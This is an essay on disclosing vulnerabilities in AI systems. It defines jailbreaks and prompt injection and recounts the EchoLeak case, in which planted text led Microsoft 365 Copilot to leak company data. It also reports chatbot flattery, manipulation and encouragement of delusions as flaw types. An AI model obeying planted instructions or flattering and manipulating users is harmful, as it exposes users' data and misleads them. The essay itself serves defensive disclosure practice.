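# How vulnerability information about AI systems should flow between vendors, defenders and the public

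## What a vulnerability in an AI system is, and who can use knowledge of it

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a weakness in a computer system. The system's maker can use this information to repair the weakness, but a criminal can use it to break in. Software companies and security researchers have spent about thirty years working out who should be told, and how soon. The same questions now arise for AI models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data, and for AI agents, which are models with access to tools such as a mailbox or a web browser.

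A person who finds a weakness in a model or agent can tell the company that made it, sell the information, share it within a closed group, report it to a government or publish it. Most of the evidence about these choices comes from ordinary software. How well it applies to AI systems depends on the kind of weakness, who can do something about it, and what fixing it involves.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

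The broadest term is *flaw*, which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A chatbot that gives wrong drug doses has a flaw even if nobody tried to cause the error. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone can deliberately exploit to cause harm. An *incident* is an event in which harm, loss or a breach of policy has already happened.

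Models routinely make mistakes, so a single bad output seldom proves much. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a spam filter, where a report that one junk message got through is of little use but a report of an easy way to get messages past the filter is valuable. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, so whether something is a flaw depends on the developer's own documentation.

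A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. *Prompt injection* is text that an attacker plants in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and that the system then follows as an instruction. Users have good reason to want warnings about prompt injection because they are usually its victims, but warning them about jailbreaks achieves little because the user is usually the attacker.

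It also matters whether a weakness is in an AI product's model or in the ordinary software around it, which stores conversations, fetches documents and checks permissions. An error in the code that loads a model file is a conventional bug that a programmer can correct. By contrast, CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, a copy of the prompt-injection entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, traces a model's tendency to follow planted instructions to the design of language models, which treat all instructions as legitimate and often have no way to identify malicious ones.

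This distinction partly determines whether a weakness gets a public identifier. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number, so that people know they are discussing the same one. Several hundred organisations, many of them software makers, issue the numbers for their own areas. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) count a weakness as a vulnerability only if an attacker can use it to expose information, tamper with it, make a system unavailable or otherwise break a security policy. Issuers may not refuse a number merely because the product uses AI. But the rules advise against counting a way around "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific defect. A model's trained refusals look a lot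 like imperfect detection, so many jailbreaks probably don't qualify for a number.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never receive CVE identifiers. It says every model is susceptible to hostile inputs, so an identifier for one model would give its users nothing to act on. It blames the application that exposes the model without access controls or monitoring. NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model that an attacker has corrupted by poisoning its training data, because the bad file is a distinct thing people can track. The CVE Board (2025), which oversees the programme, similarly heard from its AI working group that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

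*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes a simpler, outcome-oriented view, in which a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whatever mechanism produced the leak. Of the 264 AI companies in the paper's survey, only 18% had a disclosure policy that addressed AI security. Among policies that dealt with AI security risks, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection and 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks.

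The public catalogue of vulnerabilities contains little information about how models fail. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 and classed roughly 1.57% as relevant to AI. About two-thirds of those concerned traditional vulnerabilities. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) reports that people who test AI systems by simulated attack concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it. If both findings hold, much of the testing effort goes into weaknesses that never receive a CVE number.

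### Who can act on the information

The *finder* is the person, company or AI system that discovers a flaw, and is the first to decide who else hears of it. AI companies now find many flaws. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities they discover in other people's products, provided they notify the maker before going public.

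The *developer*, which security research calls the vendor, makes the affected system. It can change the system, look for related flaws and search its own logs for signs of an attack. A *deployer* is an organisation that runs a model or agent made by someone else. It often cannot retrain the model, but it can cut an agent off from sensitive files, require a human to approve certain actions, or switch the system off. To do this, it needs to know which product has the problem and what reduces the risk, but rarely how the attack works. An individual *user* can do less, but can stop using the product or keep private material away from it.

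An *attacker* can use the information directly, sell it, or study it for hints about similar systems. A *government* can pass warnings to hospitals and power companies and protect its own networks. Its intelligence services may also want to keep a vulnerability secret to use it themselves.

Developers of similar products can also use knowledge of a flaw, because some flaws are *transferable*, meaning that they affect several developers' systems. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of AI flaw reports do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to contact each affected company separately.

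Several institutions move this information around. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts reports about anybody's products and helps finders and developers deal with each other. A *bug bounty* is a developer's standing offer to pay for reports of flaws in its own systems. An *ISAC*, or information sharing and analysis centre, is a body whose members, usually from one industry, exchange security warnings. *Threat intelligence* is information about attackers and their methods, which companies and agencies share for free or sell by subscription. Much of it consists of *indicators*, which are machine-readable signs of an attack, such as a malicious web address.

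A CVE record is much more limited than threat intelligence. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists but not whether an organisation should deal with it first. To decide that, defenders need to know whether attackers are using the vulnerability and whether attackers could reach it in the organisation's own systems. Defenders have less to build on for AI because, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the field has no widely accepted standard even for categorising weaknesses.

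### The parts of a disclosure

A finder can disclose some of the information about a vulnerability and withhold the rest, or give different parts to different people at different times.

| Part | What a defender can do with it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists in a named product | Question the developer, restrict use of the product | A reason to look there |
| What kind of flaw it is | Check other systems for the same weakness | A narrower search |
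| How to reduce the risk | Change settings, withdraw permissions, install an update | Hints about where the weakness lies |
| Technical detail | Repair the cause, write rules to detect attacks | Much of the work of building an attack |
| A working exploit | Confirm the flaw, test the repair | A ready-made attack |

Some information about a vulnerability can be public while the rest is restricted, as with a prompt-injection vulnerability in GitLab, a platform on which programmers store and develop code. The February 2025 record for CVE-2024-3303, as CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reproduces it, lists the product, the affected versions and the type of weakness. It also links to a report with the technical description and an exploit, but labels that link as requiring permission. An administrator could tell from the record whether to update without seeing the attack.

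This separation is harder to maintain for flaws in a model's behaviour. With ordinary software, turning a technical description into an exploit usually takes a skilled programmer some work. Jailbreaks and prompt injections, however, often consist of plain language. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes techniques that range from sophisticated methods to rewording a request, and an exact description of a rewording is itself the exploit. A finder can still name the type of weakness and the product, but can safely explain less of the detail.

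### How fixing a model differs from patching software

With packaged software, the developer writes a patch, and customers remain exposed until they install it, so they have to learn that it exists. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, and whoever operates the service can change it directly. According to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022), a fix in the cloud reaches every user at once and usually requires no action from customers.

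That removes one of the standard reasons for telling the public. Cloud companies used to conclude that they need not mention such flaws at all, as Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledges. In that announcement the company undertook to publish CVE records for critical cloud vulnerabilities even when customers have nothing to install. Silence has a cost for outsiders, though. Cattell and colleagues note that users cannot readily see which version of a hosted model they are using, and that after a repair nobody can reproduce the problem. They largely have to take the developer's word that the flaw existed and that it has gone. (Much of this applies to any hosted service, AI or not, so research on cloud software may be a better guide here than research on installed programs.)

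A more model-specific problem is that a repair can leave the flaw in place. A programmer can remove an error in ordinary software by correcting the faulty line of code, but a model has no such line, so its developer may have to retrain it, alter its architecture or redefine what it is for. It is often easier to improve a safeguard so that it catches the reported attack, which then works less often or only in a different wording. Resilient Cyber predicts that jailbreaks, as a class of problem, "will never be fully solved", a strong claim but one that fits the weakness catalogue's explanation of prompt injection. The details of an attack may therefore still be harmful after the fix, because someone who reads them later may find a variation that works.

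Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download them and run their own copy. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot recall the copies already downloaded. Old installed software has the same problem, but its owners generally want the update. Whether users of a downloaded model want a corrected version depends on the flaw. A company whose agent follows planted instructions will be glad to replace the model. Someone who relies on a jailbreak to get forbidden help will keep the old one, and giving the developer advance notice of the flaw will not fix that person's copy.

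### A worked case: EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, discovered that an outsider could get it to disclose a company's internal data without any employee doing anything. They called the vulnerability, a form of prompt injection, EchoLeak. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), they had studied the product for about three months, and they reported the vulnerability to Microsoft's security response centre.

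Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to that month. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said the repair took five months, which he called "on the (very) high side", partly because the problem was new and it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Aim withheld its research until the fix was complete, then published it on 11 June. For about five months, then, the finder and the developer knew of the flaw while the public did not. If someone had told customers how, they might have restricted what Copilot could read during that time.

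Microsoft described the vulnerability in one sentence in the public record, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces in full. The record has a dash where the GitLab record has version numbers, and a tag for services that exist only on the provider's servers. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10. Analysts at NIST, the US standards institute, gave it 7.5 because they did not share Microsoft's judgement that an attack could reach beyond the faulty component and alter some data. Microsoft filed the vulnerability under the general category for injection rather than the specific one for prompt injection, so anyone searching only the specific category would miss it. Readers had to go to Aim's own report, which the record links to, for the technical account.

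The dates in the record also understate how long the vulnerability stayed secret. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) defines a "disclosure gap" as the number of days between reserving a CVE number and publishing it. Microsoft reserved this number on 9 April, which makes the gap 63 days. But the company had known about the vulnerability since January, so the measure leaves out more than two months.

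Within Copilot, only Microsoft had to act. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* explains that users had nothing to do and that the notice served only for transparency. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had affected no customers. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation in the record. Both statements may well be right, but outsiders have little means of checking them because the service runs on Microsoft's machines.

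Gruss thought that similar weaknesses could exist in other companies' agents, since many of them process trusted instructions and untrusted data together, and that the lasting remedy was to redesign the agents. Aim published partly so that the makers of these agents would "wake up". It was also offering interim protections to clients adopting such agents, so its advice on reducing the risk went to paying customers, although its warning was public.

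Microsoft has since published records for more information disclosure vulnerabilities in the same product, including *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and *CVE-2026-42824*. Microsoft had already fixed both centrally, and customers did not need to do anything. The one-sentence description of CVE-2026-42824 is close to the one for EchoLeak. An outsider cannot tell from such short descriptions whether Microsoft had found a new flaw or another route to the old one.

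## The case for publishing straight away

For about five months, companies used Microsoft 365 Copilot without knowing that an outsider could make it disclose their data. Supporters of *full disclosure*, the practice of publishing all the details of a vulnerability, object to that kind of silence because they think people at risk should be told about a danger early, even when no fix exists.

### The full-disclosure tradition

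In the early years of computing, people who found a vulnerability quietly told the software's maker. From 1988 the coordination centre CERT collected such reports, alerted the makers and published the details once a fix existed. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), the security expert Bruce Schneier blamed this arrangement for leaving many vulnerabilities unfixed for years. CERT would not publish without a fix, so the makers had no reason to hurry, and some of them threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

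Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993, broke with this practice. In *Usage guidelines for BUGTRAQ*, the list's moderator, writing as Aleph One (1996), invited detailed discussion of weaknesses in Unix systems, including how to exploit and repair them. In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Jeremy Rauch (1999) wrote that full disclosure was meant to "arm the security-conscious with the knowledge necessary to evaluate risks". Rauch was a founder of SecurityFocus, which by then ran the list.

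One argument for publishing straight away was that it put pressure on developers. Schneier thought a vague warning was useless for this, because the developer could call the flaw unreal or merely theoretical. He thought only full details, including demonstration code, would make the developer act. The reluctance he complained of was real and long-lasting. *A Mixed Methods Probe into the Direct Disclosure of Software Vulnerabilities* found that software producers were still unwilling to engage with private reports in the 2000s and early 2010s.

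Supporters also argued that users cannot protect themselves from a problem they have never heard of. Rauch would rather know about a problem that had no patch than remain exposed to a secret one. Elias Levy, known as Aleph One, extended the point to outsiders who help users. In *Can we afford full disclosure of security holes?*, Levy (2001) asked how, without details, anyone but the vendor could develop a countermeasure, update a vulnerability scanner or check that a patch worked. He also asked what people should do when the vendor no longer existed.

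The remaining argument was that attackers may already know about the flaw. According to Rauch, exploits often circulated for months or years before the maker heard of the flaw, and others surfaced between the private report and the patch. In those cases secrecy mainly kept defenders ignorant. Rauch gave no figures for how often this happened, and admitted that it was hard to tell what attackers were using. He also credited open discussion with nearly stopping new attacks based on buffer overruns, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for. That claim was premature, because two years later a worm was spreading through a flaw of that type in Microsoft's web server.

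Few of these people wanted every flaw published on the day somebody found it. In a 1999 message, *Administrivia*, Aleph One advised finders to give the vendor a week or two to reply and then a reasonable time to produce a fix. They should post immediately if they could find no contact, if the vendor had abandoned the product, or if attackers were probably using the flaw and silence would do more harm. But he still wanted the list to receive a report that bypassed the vendor rather than no report. John Cartwright (2013), in *The [Full-Disclosure] FAQ*, who administered a later list, took a different view. He did not want every bug published, but thought that anyone who published one should give all the necessary details.

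### A model of when finders should publish

In *To Disclose or Not?* (2007), Nizovtsev and Thursby asked when a well-meaning finder does better to publish a flaw than to tell only the maker. Their working version, *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*, gives the algebra. The model has $W$ well-meaning users and $B$ attackers, all equally likely to find the same flaw. A well-meaning finder always tells the maker, then decides whether to tell everyone else. An attacker who knows of the flaw attacks one randomly chosen user per round. A round is the average time between one discovery of the flaw and the next.

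Publication informs every attacker at once. A given user's chance of being a victim is then $B/W$, and the expected loss is

$$\frac{\varepsilon BC}{W}$$

where $C$ is the damage from one attack and $\varepsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the sooner attacks follow publication. The wave of attacks forces the maker to issue a patch, which ends the danger for everybody.

Silence costs less at first. But in the basic version of the model the maker does nothing until somebody publishes, while more and more attackers find the flaw by themselves. If all other finders keep quiet, publishing is still the better choice when

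$$(B+W)(1-\delta)^2 < \frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight people give today to a loss one round away. It is close to 1 if they care about the future or if the next discovery will come soon. Suppose there are 2,000 people and attacks follow publication immediately, so $\varepsilon$ is 1. If $\delta$ is 0.99, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.99, so the finder should publish. If $\delta$ drops to 0.97, the left side rises to 1.8 and exceeds the right side, which is 0.97, so silence is better.

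The case for publishing straight away is stronger when there are more attackers or the flaw is easier to find. It is weaker when users can write their own fix or the maker reliably produces one. If one discovery in a hundred leads to publication and the maker always fixes flaws within thirty rounds, publication comes before the fix in only 26% of cases.

In Nizovtsev and Thursby's model, all users are alike, so what is best for one is best for all. A ban on publication therefore raises total losses whenever finders would have chosen to publish. This is a reasonable argument against punishing finders, but it assumes that publication produces an immediate patch and that the patch protects everyone. Arora, Telang and Xu, whose rival model Nizovtsev and Thursby cite, concluded that neither instant disclosure nor permanent secrecy was best.

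Nizovtsev and Thursby write that finders are more likely to publish when more detail becomes known, but their formula implies that finders are less likely to. The formula makes more sense, since faster attacks make publication more harmful. The exact wording of a jailbreak is already a working attack, so the delay is close to zero and $\varepsilon$ is close to 1, which makes finders less likely to publish under the formula.

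### The oss-security debate of 2026

Maintainers of open-source software reopened the question when they began receiving large numbers of vulnerability reports produced with AI tools. Jeremy Stanley handles vulnerability reports for OpenStack, a system for running cloud services. On 28 April he started a discussion titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) on oss-security, a public mailing list. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find anything a researcher had found with a language model, and to "give up trying to pretend there's any point to working it under embargo". Under an embargo, the people who know of a flaw agree to keep it private for a set period.

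Stanley gave his practical reasons the next day. So many private reports were coming in that embargoes were being broken by accident before fixes were ready. Overworked developers were also asking public AI services for help with reports that were supposed to be secret. If he made reports public on arrival, a much larger community could help with the fixes.

Some of Stanley's colleagues preferred the existing system. They told him that certain business contracts forbid AI companies from training their models on customers' prompts. New data also took about six months to reach public models, well beyond his projects' 90-day limit on embargoes. And the services were slow and expensive, so calling the flaws trivial to find was an exaggeration. As a compromise, Stanley decided to keep urging colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful with public AI services during the necessary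 ones.

Other maintainers had evidence that different people were finding the same flaws. Clemens Lang, of Red Hat's cryptography team, reported duplicates from independent groups during embargoes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, saw duplicates within the few days it took to merge a fix. Douglas Bagnall of Samba, a file-sharing project, estimated that people reported "maybe a third" of valid security bugs more than once. These are maintainers' impressions, and they cover only people who report what they find. Still, if honest researchers with ordinary tools keep finding the same bug, an attacker will probably find it too.

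Jacob Bachmeyer concluded that maintainers should refuse embargoes for flaws found with public language models, because "you do not know who else may have used the same tool". He added that the work embargoes require can delay the patch. Willy Tarreau, another kernel developer, agreed that embargoes "now play against security". He had begun to release fixes quickly and leave unneeded details out of the accompanying notes.

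Those who replied identified real drawbacks. Bagnall pointed out that language models also make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit, so it is more important that everyone patches at the same time. Yves-Alexis Perez, in an exchange that Kroah-Hartman quoted, complained that quiet fixes like Tarreau's leave people who build on the software unaware that a change matters for security. ROI AI, a firm that had reported about a dozen issues to OpenStack, said it would not have reported one serious flaw had it known that the project would make it public. Instant publication could therefore reduce the number of reports a project receives.

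The kernel developers went further than Stanley. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 6 May that a bug found with standard AI tools "pretty much by definition IS NOT SECRET". Tarreau (2026) replied in *Documentation* that this was "only 99.9% true" and wanted an exception for unusually skilled work. Joshua Peisach objected in the same thread that hardly anyone may have noticed a bug that anyone could find, and that publication draws attention to it. The developers adopted the rule anyway. They now tell people who used AI to find a bug, in the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* guide, to treat it as public but to withhold the reproducer, a demonstration that triggers the bug, unless maintainers ask for it privately.

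This policy is narrower than Bugtraq's. The kernel developers want the bug discussed in the open but hold back the part most useful to an attacker.

The debate was about ordinary software that AI had examined, and only some of it applies to flaws in AI systems themselves. Duplicate discoveries seem likely in AI systems too, because many people can test the same chatbot with the same tools, but the maintainers' figures don't measure those duplicates. Stanley's hope that outsiders will help with repairs applies much less, because they cannot retrain a company's private model. Kernel developers can merge a fix within days, whereas Microsoft needed months to fix EchoLeak.

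### What early publication could do for users of AI

The argument that publishing lets users protect themselves carries over best to AI systems. If a type of prompt injection has no complete fix, a finder who waits for one may wait indefinitely, and the user's own caution may be the main defence. Someone who knows that an email assistant can obey instructions planted in a message can keep it away from confidential mail.

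Deployers can do more, and quickly, because they can restrict an agent's permissions without waiting for the developer. A warning that names the product and the dangerous permission is enough for this. (Companies that build detectors for such attacks do need examples of the planted text, and Shostack + Friends Blog's *Towards an Economic Analysis of Disclosure* notes that security vendors who must write their own exploits deliver protection later.)

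Another reason to publish straight away is that a finder who wants to keep a transferable flaw private has to trust every affected developer, and may not know who they all are. Levy argued in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (2001) that closed groups leak and that larger ones leak more, and named several vulnerabilities that had already leaked from small groups. A public warning reaches small developers whom nobody thought to contact. It also reaches attackers, who may be able to use the flaw against all the products at once, so the argument supports an early warning better than publishing the attack.

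### Users who cannot act

Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made the main objection in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). Five recent worms (programs that spread themselves between computers) had used vulnerabilities for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions. Patches had existed for as long as a year, but few people had installed them. Culp thought administrators didn't need to know how to attack a system in order to protect it, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.

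Levy had already disputed one of these examples. He wrote that the Code Red worm used a different and more sophisticated attack than the published report described, and that the worm's predecessor had used a flaw with no public details. But he accepted that the announcement had apparently triggered Code Red's release, and conceded elsewhere that detailed disclosure "hurts people that do not keep up with security", at least in the short term. Nizovtsev and Thursby's model omits this harm because its users are all alike and a patch protects them all at once.

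Hosted AI services remove part of Culp's objection, because a central fix protects even customers who would never have installed a patch. Until then, however, those customers may have no defence. If a bug in a chatbot's servers exposes stored conversations, users cannot fix it or take back what they have already typed. Publishing before the fix gives attackers an opportunity, while most users can do little except stop using the service. The remaining argument for early publication is that it puts pressure on the developer, but a finder can also do that by setting a private deadline.

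The objection is strongest against publishing jailbreaks that get a model to give seriously dangerous help. The potential victims are members of the public, who have no settings they can change to protect themselves. Schneier supported full disclosure but opposed publishing vulnerabilities in critical systems that nobody could easily fix and whose exploitation would cause serious harm. Such a jailbreak fits that description, especially if people have already downloaded the model's weights.

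The case for immediate publication is strongest for prompt injection in agents that deployers can restrict, especially when attackers are already using the flaw or the developer does not respond. Even then, many small businesses and individual users will never read a security mailing list, so a finder who publishes on the first day is relying on deployers to notice the warning before attackers work out the remaining details of the attack.

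## The case for telling the developer first

In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix, and publishes after the fix or when a deadline passes.

The main argument for telling the developer first is that the developer can usually do the most about the flaw, particularly in a hosted model, where one repair protects every customer. The old practice of reporting quietly to CERT had the same advantage but put no pressure on developers. Coordinated disclosure adds that pressure because the finder can publish whether or not the fix is ready.

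AI companies accept telling the developer first when they find flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits the company to reporting such vulnerabilities to vendors and open-source maintainers. There is less agreement about how the practice should work when outsiders find flaws in AI companies' own models.

### How coordinated disclosure works

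The US cybersecurity agency CISA, with the NSA and Japanese, Dutch and British partners, described the procedure in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The advice is for software makers and companies that run online services, so most of it also applies to hosted AI products, with some differences at each step.

Before anyone finds a flaw, the developer should publish a policy that explains where to send reports, which systems outsiders may test and which methods they must avoid. Someone who finds a flaw then exploits it only as far as necessary to confirm it, and sends the developer a summary and ideally a minimal demonstration. CISA advises developers not to handle these reports through customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident.

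Next, the developer confirms the flaw. CISA suggests replying to the report within a set time, such as two or three business days, then judging how serious the flaw is. With ordinary software, the developer can usually run the demonstration and see whether it works. A model may respond differently each time, so a useful report also has to show how often the attack succeeds.

The developer then prepares a fix, such as a patch or a change of settings, and asks the finder to check it. CISA also wants developers to look for the same kind of mistake elsewhere. Both checks probably matter more for a model than for ordinary software, because a new safeguard may catch only the wording in the report, and the finder is well placed to try other wordings.

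If the flaw affects other companies' products, those companies need to know about it before the public does. The original developer, the finder or a coordinator can tell them. But CISA warns that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak, since anyone who knows of a flaw can disclose it.

Finally, the finder and the developer agree on a date and publish. Their notice should list the affected versions, the cause, the severity, the remedies and any known attacks, on a page that doesn't require a login. CISA opposes confidentiality agreements that prevent publication. It also opposes *silent fixes*, where a developer fixes a vulnerability without mentioning it, because customers are much less likely to install an update if they don't know what it is for. For hosted services, the stronger reasons to publish are to hold the developer to account and to warn the makers of similar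 products.

A neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC, which also accepts anonymous reports, can help at any of these stages. According to CISA, a coordinator can act as the finder's main contact, assess the vulnerability, assign a CVE number and arrange for all the affected companies to publish at the same time. A coordinator is most useful when a developer ignores the finder, or when several companies have the same flaw and an early announcement by one would expose the others' customers.

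A coordinator can also publish a record of a flaw that the usual catalogue doesn't cover. Cattell and colleagues mention a weakness that the security company Skylight Cyber found in Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. CERT/CC issued a public note about it, but the weakness never received a CVE number.

### Extending the practice to every kind of flaw

Cattell and colleagues want developers to also accept reports of biased or otherwise unwanted behaviour, even if no attacker is involved. They call this *coordinated flaw disclosure*.

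They judge a flaw against the developer's own documentation, so they want that documentation to be an expanded *model card*, which explains what a model is for and where it falls short. The developer would state the system's purpose, with measurable targets where possible, and list the known problems it doesn't expect to fix within a year. In one example, the developer of an image generator promises to depict people in various professions at the demographic rates of the United States. In another, the developer of a malware detector promises a false-alarm rate of 0.001.

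Outsiders can test the error rates a developer promises. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001, about ten of 10,000 harmless files would be wrongly flagged, so a finder who sends in ten such files has shown nothing new. If a fair sample of that size produced fifty false alarms, the developer would have a real problem, though some failures are so serious that a single case is enough.

The finder submits the inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. The developer checks whether they support the finder's claim and then whether they violate the model card. If it accepts the report, it keeps the examples and reruns them on later versions, because a flaw that disappears from one version can come back in the next.

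Cattell and colleagues mostly deal with how to judge a flaw. A March 2025 paper by Longpre, Appel and 32 others concentrates on getting reports to the right people. Longpre and Appel summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, where they say that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. The group proposes a standard report form, legal protection for researchers, bounties that cover safety flaws as well as security ones, and a central Disclosure Coordination Center.

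The proposed standard report identifies the system, the time, the policy the flaw violates and the steps to reproduce it. If the flaw is in a model's outputs, the finder should also say how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. The proposed center would pass each report to everyone who might help with the repair, such as data suppliers, model developers, hosting services and app developers. It would tell the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of that delay and help handle developers' requests for more time.

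This is close to what CERT/CC already does for software, and CERT/CC accepts reports about AI. A new organisation would have to offer more than another place to send reports. Part of the problem may be that AI researchers don't know about CERT/CC. When Longpre and colleagues talked to people who look for AI flaws, many were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and even fewer knew about the coordinators.

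### FLARE-AI: one report for several recipients

FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting system that Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, is a more modest solution. It connects the existing recipients of flaw reports and leaves them in charge of their own procedures. Researchers had repeatedly asked the group where to report a flaw that affected several developers, and they often had to fill in several different forms.

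The group compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and public databases of AI failures. Between June and August 2025 it also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. Eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations, and nine offered a route to publication. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, as this selection shows.

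| Reporting system | Covers | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (security, via Bugcrowd) | Own systems | No | Yes | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic (via HackerOne) | Own systems | Yes | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google (AI products) | Own systems | No | Yes | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| CERT/CC | Any | Yes | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | Any | No | Yes | 18–20 | 28–45 |
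| MITRE ATLAS | Any | No | Yes | 15 | 53 |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Yes | No | 7 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | Any | Yes | Yes | 6 | 17–30 |

A long reporting form discourages finders, but a short one may leave out details the developer needs. Developers said they needed to know the model's version, whether the finder used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, and where the finder was located, since that determines the applicable law. Most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the rest to free text. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients considered this essential for deciding which reports to handle first.

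A finder using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the finder cannot submit the report and instead gets directions to the proper authorities, because merely possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine whether the report is classified as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard, and which further questions appear.

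The program then produces a machine-readable file. The finder can download it and handle the rest alone, and by default FLARE-AI keeps no copy. Otherwise the program suggests sending the report to the developers of the models the finder named, and also to CERT/CC for security vulnerabilities or to incident databases for harm that has already happened. The finder chooses among these recipients, and the program converts the report into each one's format and sends it through their automated interface or official email address. Developers receive the full technical details, while incident databases receive only what can be public.

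This removes much of the repeated form-filling, but it doesn't establish which systems share a flaw. If a finder has tested two companies' models and names only those, someone still has to check whether a third company's model has the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues leave that to CERT/CC. FLARE-AI is meant to trigger CERT/CC's procedures for cases with many parties.

Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI. The paper's evidence comes from FLARE-AI's design stage, when security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found. They asked for changes such as an "unknown" option for technical questions they couldn't answer. These sessions are a reasonable test of whether people can complete the form, but they cannot show whether developers repair flaws sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave the effects on reporting rates and coordination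 to future research.

Easier reporting could also add to the volume of reports that open-source maintainers already complain about. Some of the researchers consulted worried that people would report the same jailbreak many times with slightly different prompts, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. Without it, a developer with a small staff might spend its time sorting duplicates.

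### Which flaws call for advance notice

Even some supporters of coordinated disclosure don't want developers to hear of every flaw first. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that evaluates AI systems, divides flaws into two categories in its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy*.

For security vulnerabilities, Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree on longer and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. To qualify, a flaw must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, attackers must be able to cause concrete harm with it in the near term, and a specific, feasible fix must exist. Transluce also includes a few of the most severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as *universal* jailbreaks, which work for a broad range of forbidden requests.

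Most problems with a model's behaviour fall into the other category, including flattery of the user, manipulation, hate speech and bad responses to people in mental distress. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any advance notice. It considers whether the developer could and would fix the problem before it is made public, and whether secrecy would protect the public or merely keep consumers from choosing a safer product.

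The distinction makes sense because an attacker gains nothing from learning that a chatbot encourages delusions, but a parent or doctor might. In that case, a private period would mostly protect the developer's reputation. Prompt injection is harder to classify, since an attacker can do serious harm with it and there is often no complete fix. Read strictly, the requirement for a feasible fix would exclude many of these vulnerabilities from the normal notice period, including some that deserve it because the developer could at least limit what the agent can reach.

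Transluce also allows itself to withhold some details permanently, such as information that would mainly help people make dangerous weapons, especially if the flaw is in a model whose weights people have already downloaded. It may also keep some attack examples private so that it can later test whether the developer has fixed the general problem or only blocked the published examples.

Transluce designed the policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce says this requires evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find during independent evaluations. This gives developers some warning of how an evaluator will behave. But by that description, two evaluators could comply and still give developers very different amounts of notice.

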